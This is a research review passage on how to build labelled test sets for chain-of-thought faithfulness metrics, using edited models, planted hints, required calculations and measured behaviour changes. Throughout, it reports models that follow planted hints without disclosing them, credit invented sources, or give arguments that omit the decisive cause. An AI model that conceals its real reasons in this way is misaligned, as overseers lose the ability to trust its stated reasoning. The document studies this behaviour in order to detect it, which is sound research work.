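Zaman and Srivastava tested six metrics on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Four of the metrics damage a chain of thought and record how far the probability of the model's answer falls:

- Early Answering keeps only the first third of the text.
- Filler Tokens replaces every character with three dots.
- Adding Mistakes swaps a word for its opposite.
- Paraphrasing rewords the text. Here a fall counts against the explanation, because a harmless rewording shouldn't matter.

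Simulatability measures whether a smaller model guesses the answer more accurately with the explanation than without it. CC-SHAP compares the parts of the input that contribute to the answer with those that contribute to the explanation. It appears twice in the results because it works for both explanations written after the answer and chains of thought. Each cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen, then for Gemma.

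| Metric | FactCheck | Object Counting | Multi-hop | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP (after the answer) | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.438 / 0.658 | 0.345 / 0.898 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 | 0.501 / 0.501 |
| Early Answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 | 0.534 / 0.859 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 | 0.561 / 0.810 |
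| Adding Mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 | 0.590 / 0.639 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 | 0.535 / 0.430 |
| CC-SHAP (chain of thought) | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 | 0.318 / 0.939 |

Filler Tokens is the only metric that scores above 0.5 in all eight columns, and Zaman and Srivastava rank it best overall. Scores vary most on Analogy, where CC-SHAP scores 0.318 with one model and 0.939 with the other. This is roughly what one would expect if CC-SHAP were responding to the fixed wording of the two explanations.

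The success of Filler Tokens may also have less to do with faithfulness than the table suggests. Zaman and Srivastava tried a variant that replaces the whole explanation with a single group of three dots, however long it was, and this raised the scores further, to 0.948 and 0.928 on FactCheck. In this variant the damaged text is identical for both explanations. Write p(u) for the probability of the model's answer after explanation u, and p(dots) for its probability after the dots. Then, as long as both explanations lead to the same answer, the difference between the two scores is

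[p(u) − p(dots)] − [p(v) − p(dots)] = p(u) − p(v)

The dots cancel, so the variant gives the higher score to whichever explanation leaves the model more confident in its answer. This would explain why Qwen got the same 0.948 on FactCheck with stars, dashes, dollar signs and paragraph marks.

When the prompt contains the new fact, one explanation agrees with the prompt and the other contradicts it. A model could easily be more confident after the explanation that agrees, even if its answer never depended on the fact. A chain of thought also comes before the answer, so the "unfaithful" text may itself influence the answer. A copy that reads "Rihanna is a lawyer" just before answering could answer no partly because of that text. The label is sound if faithfulness means reporting the edited fact, but much less sound if it means that the answer depends on the text.

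If Filler Tokens depends on agreement with the prompt, it should do worse when MEMIT puts the facts in the weights. With Qwen, its score fell from 0.828 to 0.498 on FactCheck and from 0.630 to 0.496 on Object Counting, but rose from 0.561 to 0.768 on Analogy. The FactCheck drop is weak evidence because the success rate of the edits fell by nearly 50 per cent there, which leaves the labels close to random. On Object Counting, MEMIT's edits were more reliable than the prompt edits by the perplexity check, yet the metric still dropped to chance. Zaman and Srivastava found no significant difference between the editing methods outside FactCheck and conclude that the choice matters little, which may be true of the metrics taken together but not of Filler Tokens, their best one.

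Larger models gave mixed results for Filler Tokens. With instruction-tuned Qwen, its score on Analogy fell from 0.934 at 7 billion parameters to 0.358 at 32 billion and 0.218 at 72 billion. On Object Counting, it rose from 0.663 to 0.942 at 32 billion, then fell slightly to 0.903 at 72 billion. The perplexity check suggested that edits became more reliable with size, so failed edits are not an obvious explanation for the drop on Analogy.

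### Why the first version reached a different conclusion

The abstract of the paper's first version, which Zaman and Srivastava released in February 2025, reported much worse results. All the metrics often failed to beat a random baseline, and Paraphrasing was the most reliable, rather than Filler Tokens. The results differ mostly because Zaman and Srivastava turned the same kind of measurements into scores differently in the two versions.

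| Metric, task and model | First version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability, FactCheck, Qwen | 0.013 | 0.501 |
| Filler Tokens, FactCheck, Gemma | 0.280 | 0.893 |
| Filler Tokens, Object Counting, Gemma | 0.266 | 0.843 |
| Paraphrasing, Object Counting, Gemma | 0.581 | 0.385 |

In the first version, a tie counted as a failure. Simulatability nearly always produces ties, so it scored close to 0 and looked far worse than random, though it was only uninformative. Counting a tie as half a success raises its score to 0.5.

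The tie rule alone can't account for the change in Filler Tokens' score. Even if every pair that it failed on FactCheck had been a tie, its score with Gemma would have risen only from 0.280 to 0.640. The larger cause must be that the first version used the absolute change in the answer's probability, while the published one uses the signed change. In one Object Counting example, the faithful explanation is that the horse and the dog are animals. Replacing it with dots raises the probability of the right answer from 0.85 to 0.95. This rise counts in favour of the explanation under the absolute measure but against it under the signed one.

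Zaman and Srivastava defend the signed version by arguing that a model which becomes more confident without its explanation gives no evidence that the explanation was faithful. This is reasonable for Filler Tokens but odd for Paraphrasing, which is based on the idea that rewording an explanation should change nothing. The signed formula gives an explanation a higher score when rewording it makes the model more confident. Paraphrasing may therefore have fallen from first place more because of the formula than because of the metric's basic idea.

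They also dropped a seventh metric, Counterfactual Edits, which had scored 0.000 throughout. This metric inserts a word into the input and checks whether a new explanation mentions that word. A set of fixed explanation pairs cannot test a metric that needs new explanations, so the zero score was not evidence against it.

### Letting the model write the explanations

The main results use synthetic explanations, which are short sentences written to state the edited fact. Zaman and Srivastava also had each edited copy of Qwen generate its own explanation, limited to 100 tokens.

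| Metric (Qwen, prompt editing) | FactCheck: synthetic | FactCheck: model-written | Multi-hop: synthetic | Multi-hop: model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.828 | 0.485 | 0.682 | 0.507 |
| Early Answering | 0.756 | 0.505 | 0.468 | 0.485 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 | 0.596 | 0.448 | 0.670 |

The differences between synthetic and model-written explanations were not statistically significant overall, and Zaman and Srivastava recommend the synthetic ones because they are consistent and take few resources to produce. But the metrics' ranking changed. Filler Tokens fell to chance, and Paraphrasing had the best overall record.

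There are two possible reasons, and the scores can't distinguish between them. Filler Tokens may work only on one-sentence explanations that state a single fact. Or the labels may be bad, because a copy's own explanation may not be faithful to it. Zaman and Srivastava found that on Analogy and Object Counting the models' explanations often failed to reflect the edits at all. If both copies write that apples and grapes are fruit, the pair has no right order. A builder who wants natural text could keep only the pairs in which each explanation states its own copy's fact, but the set would be smaller and tilted towards unusually explicit explanations.

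### Training a known cause into a model

The idea of planting the reason is older than knowledge editing with language models. In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) altered a classifier's training data so that the classifier would learn a rule they chose. Suppose every training review that mentions cotton candy is labeled positive, whatever else it says. The trained classifier will probably rate "This cotton candy ruined my day" as positive, and a faithful explanation should point to the words "cotton candy".

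In the experiments, Sippy and colleagues picked two words at random and gave the same label to every training review that contained both, choosing the label that was rarer among those reviews. They trained a classifier and compared its predictions with this rule on unseen reviews containing the two words. They discarded any classifier that agreed with the rule less than 90 per cent of the time and tried again. The classifiers they kept agreed with the rule 95 per cent of the time on average. They then explained reviews whose label the rule had changed, and counted how many of the two words appeared among the top one to five words in the explanation.

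They used this to compare explanation methods, not metrics. A simple greedy method, which removes the words that change the output most, usually beat LIME and SHAP (a related method based on Shapley values) on the more complex classifiers but did worse on decision trees. The same classifiers could supply labelled pairs for testing metrics, each with one explanation that names the planted words and one that names two irrelevant words.

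The agreement check is useful, and causal diagnosticity has no equivalent. Zaman and Srivastava use perplexity to judge whole tasks after the fact, while Sippy and colleagues reject a model before it produces any labels. Sippy and colleagues also ran the procedure on logistic regression and decision trees, which can be inspected directly, and found that the planted words were always the most important. For the complex classifiers, agreement shows only that the model behaves as if it follows the rule. If another word always appears alongside a planted word, the classifier can use either and make the same predictions. A faithful explanation that names the other word then counts as an error.

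Sippy and colleagues reply that this affects all explanation methods in the same way on average, so repeating the procedure with new random words makes a comparison fair even if the scores aren't accurate in themselves. But the comparison can still be unfair. Suppose a planted word is perfectly correlated with another word, the classifier uses each of them half the time, and every explanation may name only one word. A perfectly faithful method names the word the classifier used, so it is marked wrong half the time, as is a method that picks one of the two words at random. More repetitions make both scores more precise but never separate the two methods. The highest correlation between any two words in the three datasets was 0.62, so this exact case didn't arise, but weaker correlations could shrink real differences between methods in the same way.

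### More certain labels on artificial models

The main advantage of planting a cause is that builders can test whether the edit worked instead of having to judge who is right about an explanation. If they check every pair, the label error rate could plausibly be far lower than for attribution methods paired with random numbers. The drawback is that the pairs come from models nobody would deploy. When a model is given a line saying that Rihanna is a researcher, the line conflicts with what the model learned in training, and a metric may respond to that conflict. Training a rule into a classifier avoids the conflict, but it tends to produce one strong, simple cause, whereas an ordinary loan decision may depend on many weak ones.

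The explanations are artificial too. Each is a sentence or so long and wrong in one known place, while a real chain of thought may give several true reasons, add a false one and leave out another true one. Methods that succeed on altered models may also not succeed on ordinary ones, which is what Karvonen and colleagues found for the interpretability tools they tested.

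## Tasks and planted hints that reveal the reason

An evaluator can sometimes learn one of a model's reasons without editing the model. Some answers are very unlikely unless the model did a particular calculation, and others appear only when the prompt contains a particular hint. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) use both kinds of evidence in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*. Their benchmark, BonaFide, has 3,066 labelled chains of thought from 10 models on 13 tasks, and its data page on Hugging Face also lists an extended set of about 19,500 rows.

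Existing metrics do poorly on BonaFide, with a best AUROC of 0.70 for whole chains and 0.59 for single steps. AUROC is the probability that a metric scores a randomly chosen faithful item above a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so 0.5 is chance.

Wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain such low scores. Suppose a share α of the chains labelled faithful are really unfaithful, a share β of those labelled unfaithful are really faithful, and the errors are unrelated to the metric's scores. Then

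measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β)(true AUROC − 0.5)

A perfect metric would score as low as 0.70 only if α and β added up to 0.6, for example if 30 per cent of the labels in each group were wrong. Smaller errors would still make every metric look somewhat worse than it is.

AUROC also differs from diagnosticity because it compares chains written for different questions and by different models. A metric could rank every explanation pair correctly and still have a poor AUROC if its scores are higher on some questions than on others. An auditor choosing between two explanations of one loan decision needs only the ranking within that pair.

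### An answer that gives away a calculation

Some of BonaFide's tasks have outputs that show which intermediate computation the model needed. The same principle is at work in an experiment by Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. They wanted to know how often models hide their use of a hint and were not building a labelled set, but their prompts could supply one:

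1. Take a graduate-level science question with four options that the model can answer. Dhoot and colleagues required a correct answer in at least two of four attempts.
2. Choose a wrong option, say C, and write a hint that leads to C without naming it. Letters stand for numbers, starting from A = 0, and the hint gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4, the remainder when the sum is divided by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which is option C.
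3. Run the model with the hint. If it answers C, it has probably worked out the hint, since the science points to another option.
4. Read the chain. If it works through the sum, it reports the calculation. If it presents C as the conclusion of an argument about chemistry, it leaves out the real reason.

The label can't be fully certain, because the model might have chosen C without the hint. A model that is right 75 per cent of the time without the hint, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, will choose C about one time in 12.

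Single steps are harder to label, because an output with only four possible values can't confirm every step before it. Suppose the chain gives D the value 7. The sum is then 30, but the remainder is still 2 and the answer is still C, so the output doesn't show whether the model used the wrong number or just wrote it down. If the chain instead gives the sum as 27, the remainder should be 3, which is option D. A model that writes 27 and then answers C can't have followed its own steps correctly, so an evaluator can tell that something in the chain is wrong. The chain with D = 7 can't be judged step by step and should be left out of a step-level set, although the label for the whole chain is fairly safe.

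A task with more possible outputs settles more of these cases. If the model had to give the sum itself, an answer of 26 would rule out D = 7. The answer still would not show whether the model added 23 and 3 in the order it wrote.

The output also doesn't show where the model did the calculation. Dhoot and colleagues measured this by comparing how accurately each model solved the hint with a chain of thought and when forced to answer at once. Nearly every model solved nearly every hint with a chain, but accuracy without one depended on the model and the type of hint. On hints that required multiplying numbers of three to five digits, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by 44 to 56 percentage points without a chain, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell by at most 12. Most models could solve simple logic puzzles at once, but gpt-oss-120b needed a chain.

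Even when a calculation looks difficult, a builder can't assume that the model did it in the text. This matters a great deal for causal faithfulness, which requires the answer to depend on the text. Opus 4.8 may write out a multiplication that it could have done without writing anything, so its answer may not depend on the written steps. Where the calculation happened is less important for explanatory faithfulness, because a chain that leaves out a decisive calculation is unfaithful either way.

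Models also tend to show their working, which gives the builder of an evaluation set too few unfaithful chains of thought. Each model followed each type of hint that required a calculation without showing that calculation at most 30 per cent of the time, even when it could have solved the hint silently.

Some outputs can reveal unfaithfulness without a planted hint. Arcuschin et al. (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, separately asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent argument each time. The two answers can't both come from one consistent comparison, so at least one argument is suspect, but an evaluator can't tell from the outputs which one to label unfaithful.

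### A hint that changes the answer

A simpler kind of hint names the wrong answer in the prompt. In the loan case, an evaluator could add a line to the application saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the model approves the application without the line and refuses it with the line, the line very probably caused the refusal. A chain of thought that mentions only the applicant's missed payment omits this probable cause.

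*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) formalizes the usual rule. Let L be the hinted answer and ŷₕ the model's answer to the hinted prompt. The rule applies only if ŷₕ = L, and the chain of thought counts as faithful if it contains the hint and unfaithful if it doesn't. This condition is meant to select cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, but it also admits cases where the model would have chosen L without the hint. Builders should also require that the model's unhinted answer differ from L.

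*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,016 of BonaFide's hinted chains, which ten models wrote in answer to 541 questions. The questions come from a test of factual knowledge, a collection of very hard expert questions and a medical diagnosis dataset. Each hint points to a wrong answer and takes one of six forms, including a user's opinion, metadata attached to the question, an error message and a claim of unauthorised access to the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues keep a chain only if its final answer follows the hint. They label it faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, and unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint or credits the answer to an invented source.

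The rule about invented sources is a good one. If a chain of thought includes a made-up textbook as the source of the answer, the reader gets a specific false reason. That is worse than not mentioning a source, and easier to label with confidence.

Only 127 of the 1,016 chains are faithful. Calling every chain unfaithful would be right 87.5 per cent of the time, so plain accuracy is a poor measure on this set. The set can also supply at most 127 pairs of a faithful and an unfaithful chain on the same question without reusing a chain. Some of these pairs would combine chains from two different models, so they would not explain the same model's output.

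### What the label leaves open

A model that gives the hinted answer may have given it without the hint. Let f be the rate at which the model gives the hinted answer with the hint, and b the rate without it. If the hint never pushes the model away from that answer, about b/f of the hinted runs that give it would have done so without the hint.

Dhoot and colleagues give enough figures to estimate this share for OLMo-3, a model whose developers have released versions from several stages of its training. They used the 100 hardest questions that every version could answer at least half the time. The final version gave the hinted answer in 10 per cent of runs with the hint and about 3 per cent without it, so roughly 30 per cent of the runs that appeared to follow the hint would have given that answer anyway. The model will seldom claim to have relied on a hint it ignored, so nearly all of the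 chains from these runs would be wrongly labelled unfaithful. Running each question many times without the hint, and dropping those where the model already favours the hinted answer, would remove most of these errors.

A chain can also mention a hint without stating any reliance on it. In the same experiment, the hint was a block of metadata containing the planted answer and a made-up success rate of 73 per cent. Dhoot and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each chain relied on the planted answer. For the final version of OLMo-3, 76 per cent of the chains judged to conceal the hint still named the metadata somewhere. Some discussed the success rate at length but never credited the planted answer. A search for words from the hint would have labelled many of these chains faithful.

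The choice of classifier can change individual labels and also the conclusions drawn about models. In results summarised on OpenTrain, Qwen3.5-27B ranked first for faithfulness under an automatic pipeline but seventh when Claude Sonnet judged the same behaviour.

Even a correct label covers only one cause. Suppose the loan model refuses the application only when the file contains both the missed payment and the manager's line. An explanation that cites only the missed payment is then true but incomplete, yet the usual rule gives it the same label as one that cites a made-up bankruptcy. The reverse problem is probably more serious for a metric. An explanation that cites the manager's line and then adds three false reasons counts as faithful, so a metric that correctly penalises the false reasons will score worse.

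*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible if the hint only changed which true considerations the model looked at, and the chain reports those considerations accurately. It is much less plausible if the model copied the hinted answer and then wrote an argument for it. A label that records only whether the chain mentions the hint can't distinguish these cases. A builder who wants the label to mean "unfaithful" rather than "silent about the hint" should favour hints that give no reason for the answer, because a faithful chain then has less to report besides the hint.

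### Finding the hint instead of measuring faithfulness

The label depends on what the chain says about the hint, so a metric might score well simply by detecting chains that discuss the hint. Wang and colleagues tested several existing metrics on the hinted chains from BonaFide, and their results support this concern. The table gives the AUROC of four metrics that need no training on labelled chains.

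| Metric | Computed with Qwen3-4B | Computed with Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.582 | 0.450 |
| Early Answering | 0.528 | 0.530 |
| Answer Tracing | 0.683 | 0.637 |
| Information Gain | 0.847 | 0.817 |

Early Answering, which did fairly well on simple facts in Zaman and Srivastava's edited models, is close to chance here. Information Gain, which uses the model's output probabilities, scores well above the 0.70 that Gur-Arieh and colleagues report as the best result for chains. The two scores are not directly comparable because Wang and colleagues used only the hinted chains.

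A more important difference is that they fed every chain to Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, regardless of which of the ten models had written it, and computed the metrics from the reading model's probabilities or internal activity. When the reading model didn't write the chain, a high score must come from the text or from how the reading model responds to it, not from observing the computation that produced the answer.

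Wang and colleagues' own detector reached 0.883 and 0.842 after training on labelled chains. It measures how strongly the reading model's internal activity points towards particular words, and the words that best distinguished faithful chains included "text", "provided" and "statement". A detector that had only learned to recognise chains discussing material in the prompt would probably rely on the same words. The overlap doesn't prove that this detector does only that, but a builder can test for the problem by adding chains in which the model mentions the hint and then rejects it. A metric that gives those chains the same scores as chains in which the model admits to following the hint is only detecting that the hint was discussed.

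One result may cast doubt on the labels. Wang and colleagues also asked two small language models directly whether each chain disclosed the hint's influence, which is nearly the definition of the label. The models' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faithful and unfaithful chains) was 0.581 and 0.425, where 0.5 is chance. Either the models were bad at this task, or the labels are harder to reproduce from the text than the definition suggests. I think the first is more likely, but it would be worth having people relabel a sample.

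### When the answer stays the same

If the hint doesn't change the answer, the experiment doesn't give us an explanation we can label faithful. Suppose the loan model approves the application with or without the manager's line. The line probably didn't matter, so an explanation can leave it out without omitting anything important. But we still don't know why the model approved the application, so the explanation could be wrong about the reason.

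In the other case, the model already gives the hinted answer without the hint. When the hint is added, it may keep that answer because of the hint, its original reasons, or both. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tests medical questions with hints to both correct and incorrect options, and reports separately how often the answer changes and how often it matches the hint. A capable model will match many correct hints because it already knew the answer, so the match rate is a poor guide to how many chains a builder can label.

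A hint that doesn't change the answer can still yield an example of an unfaithful explanation. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train models to admit when a hint changed their answer and to avoid claiming an influence the hint didn't have. If a model says it refused the loan only because of the manager's line, but also refuses it without the line, that claim is probably false. The unfaithful label is less certain if the model lists the line as one of several reasons, because the line and the missed payment may each have been enough for a refusal.

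Some changes are also hard to label. When a question has four options, a hint towards C may move the model from A to B, which shows that the hint had an effect but not that the model followed it. Hase and Potts avoid this by reducing every question to one right and one wrong option, so every change is either towards the hint or away from it. But a model that guesses will then pick the hinted option half the time, so repeated runs without the hint become more important.

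### Fewer usable cases in recent models

The method works only when hints mislead the model, and developers train models not to be misled. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) states that the company had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness. Its best earlier tests relied on subtle misbehaviour that it no longer regularly saw in recent models, so the results had stopped being meaningful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem and proposes a metric, Normalized Simulatability Gain, that doesn't need misleading hints. In their summary of the paper, Mayne and colleagues date the change to Claude Opus 4, which had begun to ignore such hints reliably.

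They add in their summary that the method "no longer works", which is too strong. In October 2026, Dhoot and colleagues published an experiment on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All eleven followed simple hints more often than chance. The rate of concealed following, minus the rate at which the model chose the hinted option without a hint, ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With 60 questions per model, that is about 2 concealed cases above chance for gpt-oss-120b and 23 for GPT-5.5.

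These figures cover only concealed cases, and a builder also needs acknowledged ones. Opus 4.8 often followed the worked-out hints but nearly always showed the calculation, so it would supply many faithful chains and very few unfaithful ones. In a labelled set drawn from several models, most of the faithful chains can easily come from one model and most of the unfaithful chains from another. A metric could then score well by detecting each model's style.

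The number of usable chains of thought can fall even within the training of a single model. OLMo-3 followed the hint in 19 per cent of runs after its first stage of fine-tuning, 15 per cent after the second and 10 per cent after the third. With 20 runs on each of 100 questions, and after subtracting the rate at which the model gives the hinted answer without the hint, that leaves roughly 380, 220 and 140 usable chains. The same amount of sampling therefore yields about a third as many chains after the third stage as after the first, and a larger share of the runs that appear to follow the hint match it by chance.

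Using different hints can provide more test cases. Hase and Potts tried twelve on gpt-oss-120b, the model with the lowest concealed rate in the other experiment. The six used in training changed its answers to general-knowledge questions 35 per cent of the time on average, and the six reserved for testing did so 16 per cent of the time. These rates count all changes, and the questions were easier and had only two options, so the results don't contradict the figure of 0.03. But they show that a low rate for one hint is weak evidence that a model resists hints in general.

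But the makeup of the evaluation set depends on which hints produce the most cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports the number of usable cases for each type of hint and the share of chains that acknowledge the hint, as judged by Claude Sonnet.

| Type of hint | Usable cases | Acknowledged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 650 | 35.5 |
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 53.9 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 77.7 |
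| Unethical | 3,232 | 79.4 |

Together these make 10,276 cases, almost certainly the same ones on which *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* compared three classifiers. Grader and unethical hints, the two types that models acknowledge most often, make up 59 per cent of the cases, so a set that pools everything will mostly test whether a metric can handle those two types. Sampling equal numbers from each type would fix this, but consistency hints have the fewest cases and would limit the set to 3,250.

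Harder questions can also produce more cases. When Dhoot and colleagues dropped the requirement that the model could answer the question, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed worked-out hints about twice as often, but followed simple hints hardly more often than before. The extra cases are less certain, because a model that doesn't know the answer is also more likely to choose the hinted option by luck.

### Choosing between hints and calculations

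A required calculation usually gives the more certain label for a whole chain, because it is easier to check whether a sum appears in the text than to judge whether a sentence discloses reliance on a hint. This approach also needn't depend on the model being easily swayed by hints. If the task itself requires the calculation, better models will complete it more often and so produce more usable outputs. Unfaithful chains are then scarce, because models usually write out the working.

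Simple hints cover more kinds of question because an evaluator can add one to almost any question with a fixed set of answers. Few ordinary questions have an output that identifies the calculation behind it. For example, the output of the bank's model would not show how much weight it gave to each of the applicant's four marks, but a planted line can at least show whether the manager influenced the model.

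Some hints are also closer to real use than others. People tell models what answer they expect, and bank files contain remarks from managers. But a science question with an answer key hidden in its metadata looks like a test, and a model may treat it as one. The most useful hints for an auditor are probably remarks that already occur in real files, even though some will be too weak to change many decisions.

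## Labelling by measured changes in behaviour

Adding a manager's line to a loan file tests only whether that line matters. An evaluator can also edit what is already in the prompt and measure how often the model's behaviour changes. This doesn't require planting a cause, and the labels can cover mistakes that models make in ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues built a set of this kind with a pipeline called CHIVE. Its labels record how an edit affects a model's behaviour, so turning them into labels on explanations takes one more step.

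### Explanations as predictions

That step depends on counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour after an edit. Someone who reads "refused because of the missed payment" would expect the bank's model to approve the same application if the missed payment were removed. If the model still refuses it, the explanation has misled them.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the idea to free-text explanations. If a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Let C* be the set of edited questions to which the explanation implies an answer, h(x′) the answer a reader infers for question x′, and o(x′) the model's real answer. Then

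precision = share of questions x′ in C* for which h(x′) = o(x′)

Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80 per cent on yes/no questions, and precision did not correlate with plausibility.

To check that the measure could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues took questions the model had answered correctly and made it justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent. If these texts were reused as labelled pairs, a metric could tell the two explanations in each pair apart just by checking which answer each one supports.

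Precision also gives an explanation credit for predictions the observer could have made without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the usual remedy, which is to ask the predictor P twice:

first prediction = P(x, y, x′)

second prediction = P(x, y, e, x′)

Here x is the original input, y the model's answer, x′ the edited input and e the explanation. Only the improvement from the first prediction to the second counts in the explanation's favour.

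Even then, an explanation can be faithful without being simulatable. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, but no human could use them to predict the model's behaviour.

### From a coding mistake to a label

CHIVE draws most of its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. One user asked for an explanation of a 50-line animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. The explanation from Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model, gave the range as 2 to 9.

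The pipeline found this mistake by sampling 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and rated how unexpected the behaviour was. It also wrote a yes/no question that could identify the behaviour in a single response, in this case whether the response puts the top of the range at or near max. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered that question for every response, and answered yes for 26 of the 30.

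An Opus agent then tried to find the cause. It runs about 10 to 15 experiments per investigation. In each one, it edits the prompt, draws 30 new responses and has Sonnet answer the same question again. When the agent renamed the parameters from max and min to a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. A judge model then scored how well the experiments supported the agent's explanation, and the pipeline kept investigations that averaged at least 8 out of 10 over five readings.

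Karvonen and colleagues take up to four claims from each investigation. Each claim is that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points in either direction. They label a claim true if the measured change is 50 points or more and false if it is 15 or less. They leave out claims that fall in between, which keeps sampling error from deciding a label when the real change is close to 30 points.

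The agent's report on randomNum gives results for several edits. The table applies the cut-offs to them, though at most four became claims.

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the mistake (%) | Change (points) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 87 | | |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3 | 83 | True |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7 | 80 | True |
| Rename only max, to a | 17 | 70 | True |
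| Ask the model to find bugs | 43 | 43 | Left out |
| Rename max and min to upper and lower | 57 | 30 | Left out |
| Add a comment saying what each parameter does | 73 | 13 | False |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93 | 7 | False |

The rule leaves out some edits that have real effects. Asking for bugs halved the mistake, but the rule has no label for partial causes. The two names also have a joint effect, like the short credit history and high utilisation in the loan case. Changing either name alone removes most of the mistake, so the separate effects add up to far more than 87 points.

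Karvonen and colleagues say that the labels are valid however good the investigator is, because they come from new responses rather than from the investigator's judgement. This is mostly right, since a weak investigator would run less interesting experiments but measure them in the same way. The labels still depend on Sonnet reading each response correctly, and on the description of the edit, which a model writes without access to the result.

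### Why the written explanation is not the label

Each investigation also produces a written explanation. For randomNum, the explanation is that the names max and min led Gemma to expect a range between those two values. Karvonen and colleagues do not treat these explanations as ground truth, because many are probably partly wrong or miss an important cause.

The randomNum report supports their caution. It lists as "refuted" the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out a bug in order to stay helpful, because the mistake persisted in 43 per cent of responses when the prompt asked for bugs. But that was down from 87 per cent. The experiment suggests that the names matter more, and it may be weak evidence about Gemma's wish to be helpful, but it hardly refutes the idea. A judge who used the report as an answer key could mark down an explanation for mentioning something that roughly halved the error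 rate.

Grading explanations against the experiments did not work well either. Karvonen and colleagues found a language model unreliable as a grader, because an explanation often names something close to what an experiment tested without matching it. Long explanations could also score well by making many guesses, one of which was right.

A builder can still make explanation pairs from the claims. One explanation could be that Gemma misstated the range because of the parameter names, and the other that it did so because of the surrounding animation code. Editing the names changed how often the mistake occurred by 83 points, and editing the animation code changed it by 7, so the first explanation is very probably more faithful. Such pairs should be harder to judge than pairs that compare an attribution method with random numbers, since the investigator thought the wrong explanation plausible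 enough to test.

As with planted hints, the label is less safe if either of two causes is enough to produce the behaviour.

The same method can show what a chain of thought leaves out. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model chose it in all 30 responses, and its chain of thought described the show as a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The chain of thought therefore omits a decisive cause, the show's position in the list. Fame may still have mattered, and testing that would take another edit, such as putting an obscure show first.

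### What the filters removed

The Gemma run produced 4,433 claims from 1,408 investigations. Karvonen and colleagues then applied three filters, because a measured change in behaviour doesn't always make a good test item. For example, a story's heroine may change from Sarah to Anna after almost any edit, for no reason a reader could be expected to predict.

| Stage | Claims left | Removed at this stage |
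|---|---|---|
| All claims | 4,433 | |
| Concrete mechanism, then balanced between true and false | 1,637 | 2,796 |
| Reproducible | 1,433 | 204 |
| Only one thing changed | 1,294 | 139 |

For the concreteness filter, a judge model scores the mechanism behind the behaviour from 1 (a vague association) to 4 (concrete and unambiguous), and claims scoring 3 or 4 pass. Karvonen and colleagues then discard claims until half are true and half false. They report only the combined loss from these two steps, which ranges from 32 to 67 per cent across their five runs. They say the concreteness filter removes one-third to two-thirds of the claims, but that figure probably includes the balancing too, because it is almost the same as the combined range.

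Between 47 and 53 per cent of the unfiltered claims are true. If the filter left that mix unchanged, we estimate that balancing accounts for at most about 100 of the 2,796 removed claims and the filter for the rest. The mix probably changed little, because true and false claims from one investigation usually concern the same mechanism and so should pass or fail the filter together. Karvonen and colleagues released the unfiltered claims and the filter code, so a builder could check this.

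For the reproducibility filter, an agent reads the description of the edit, makes the edit again in its own way and measures the result. About one claim in eight failed, a rough estimate of how often a label depended on the exact wording of an edit. The last filter removes edits that changed several things at once. These two filters left the set slightly unbalanced between true and false claims. The final set has 682 true claims and 612 false ones, so the filters must have removed about 136 true claims and 207 false ones.

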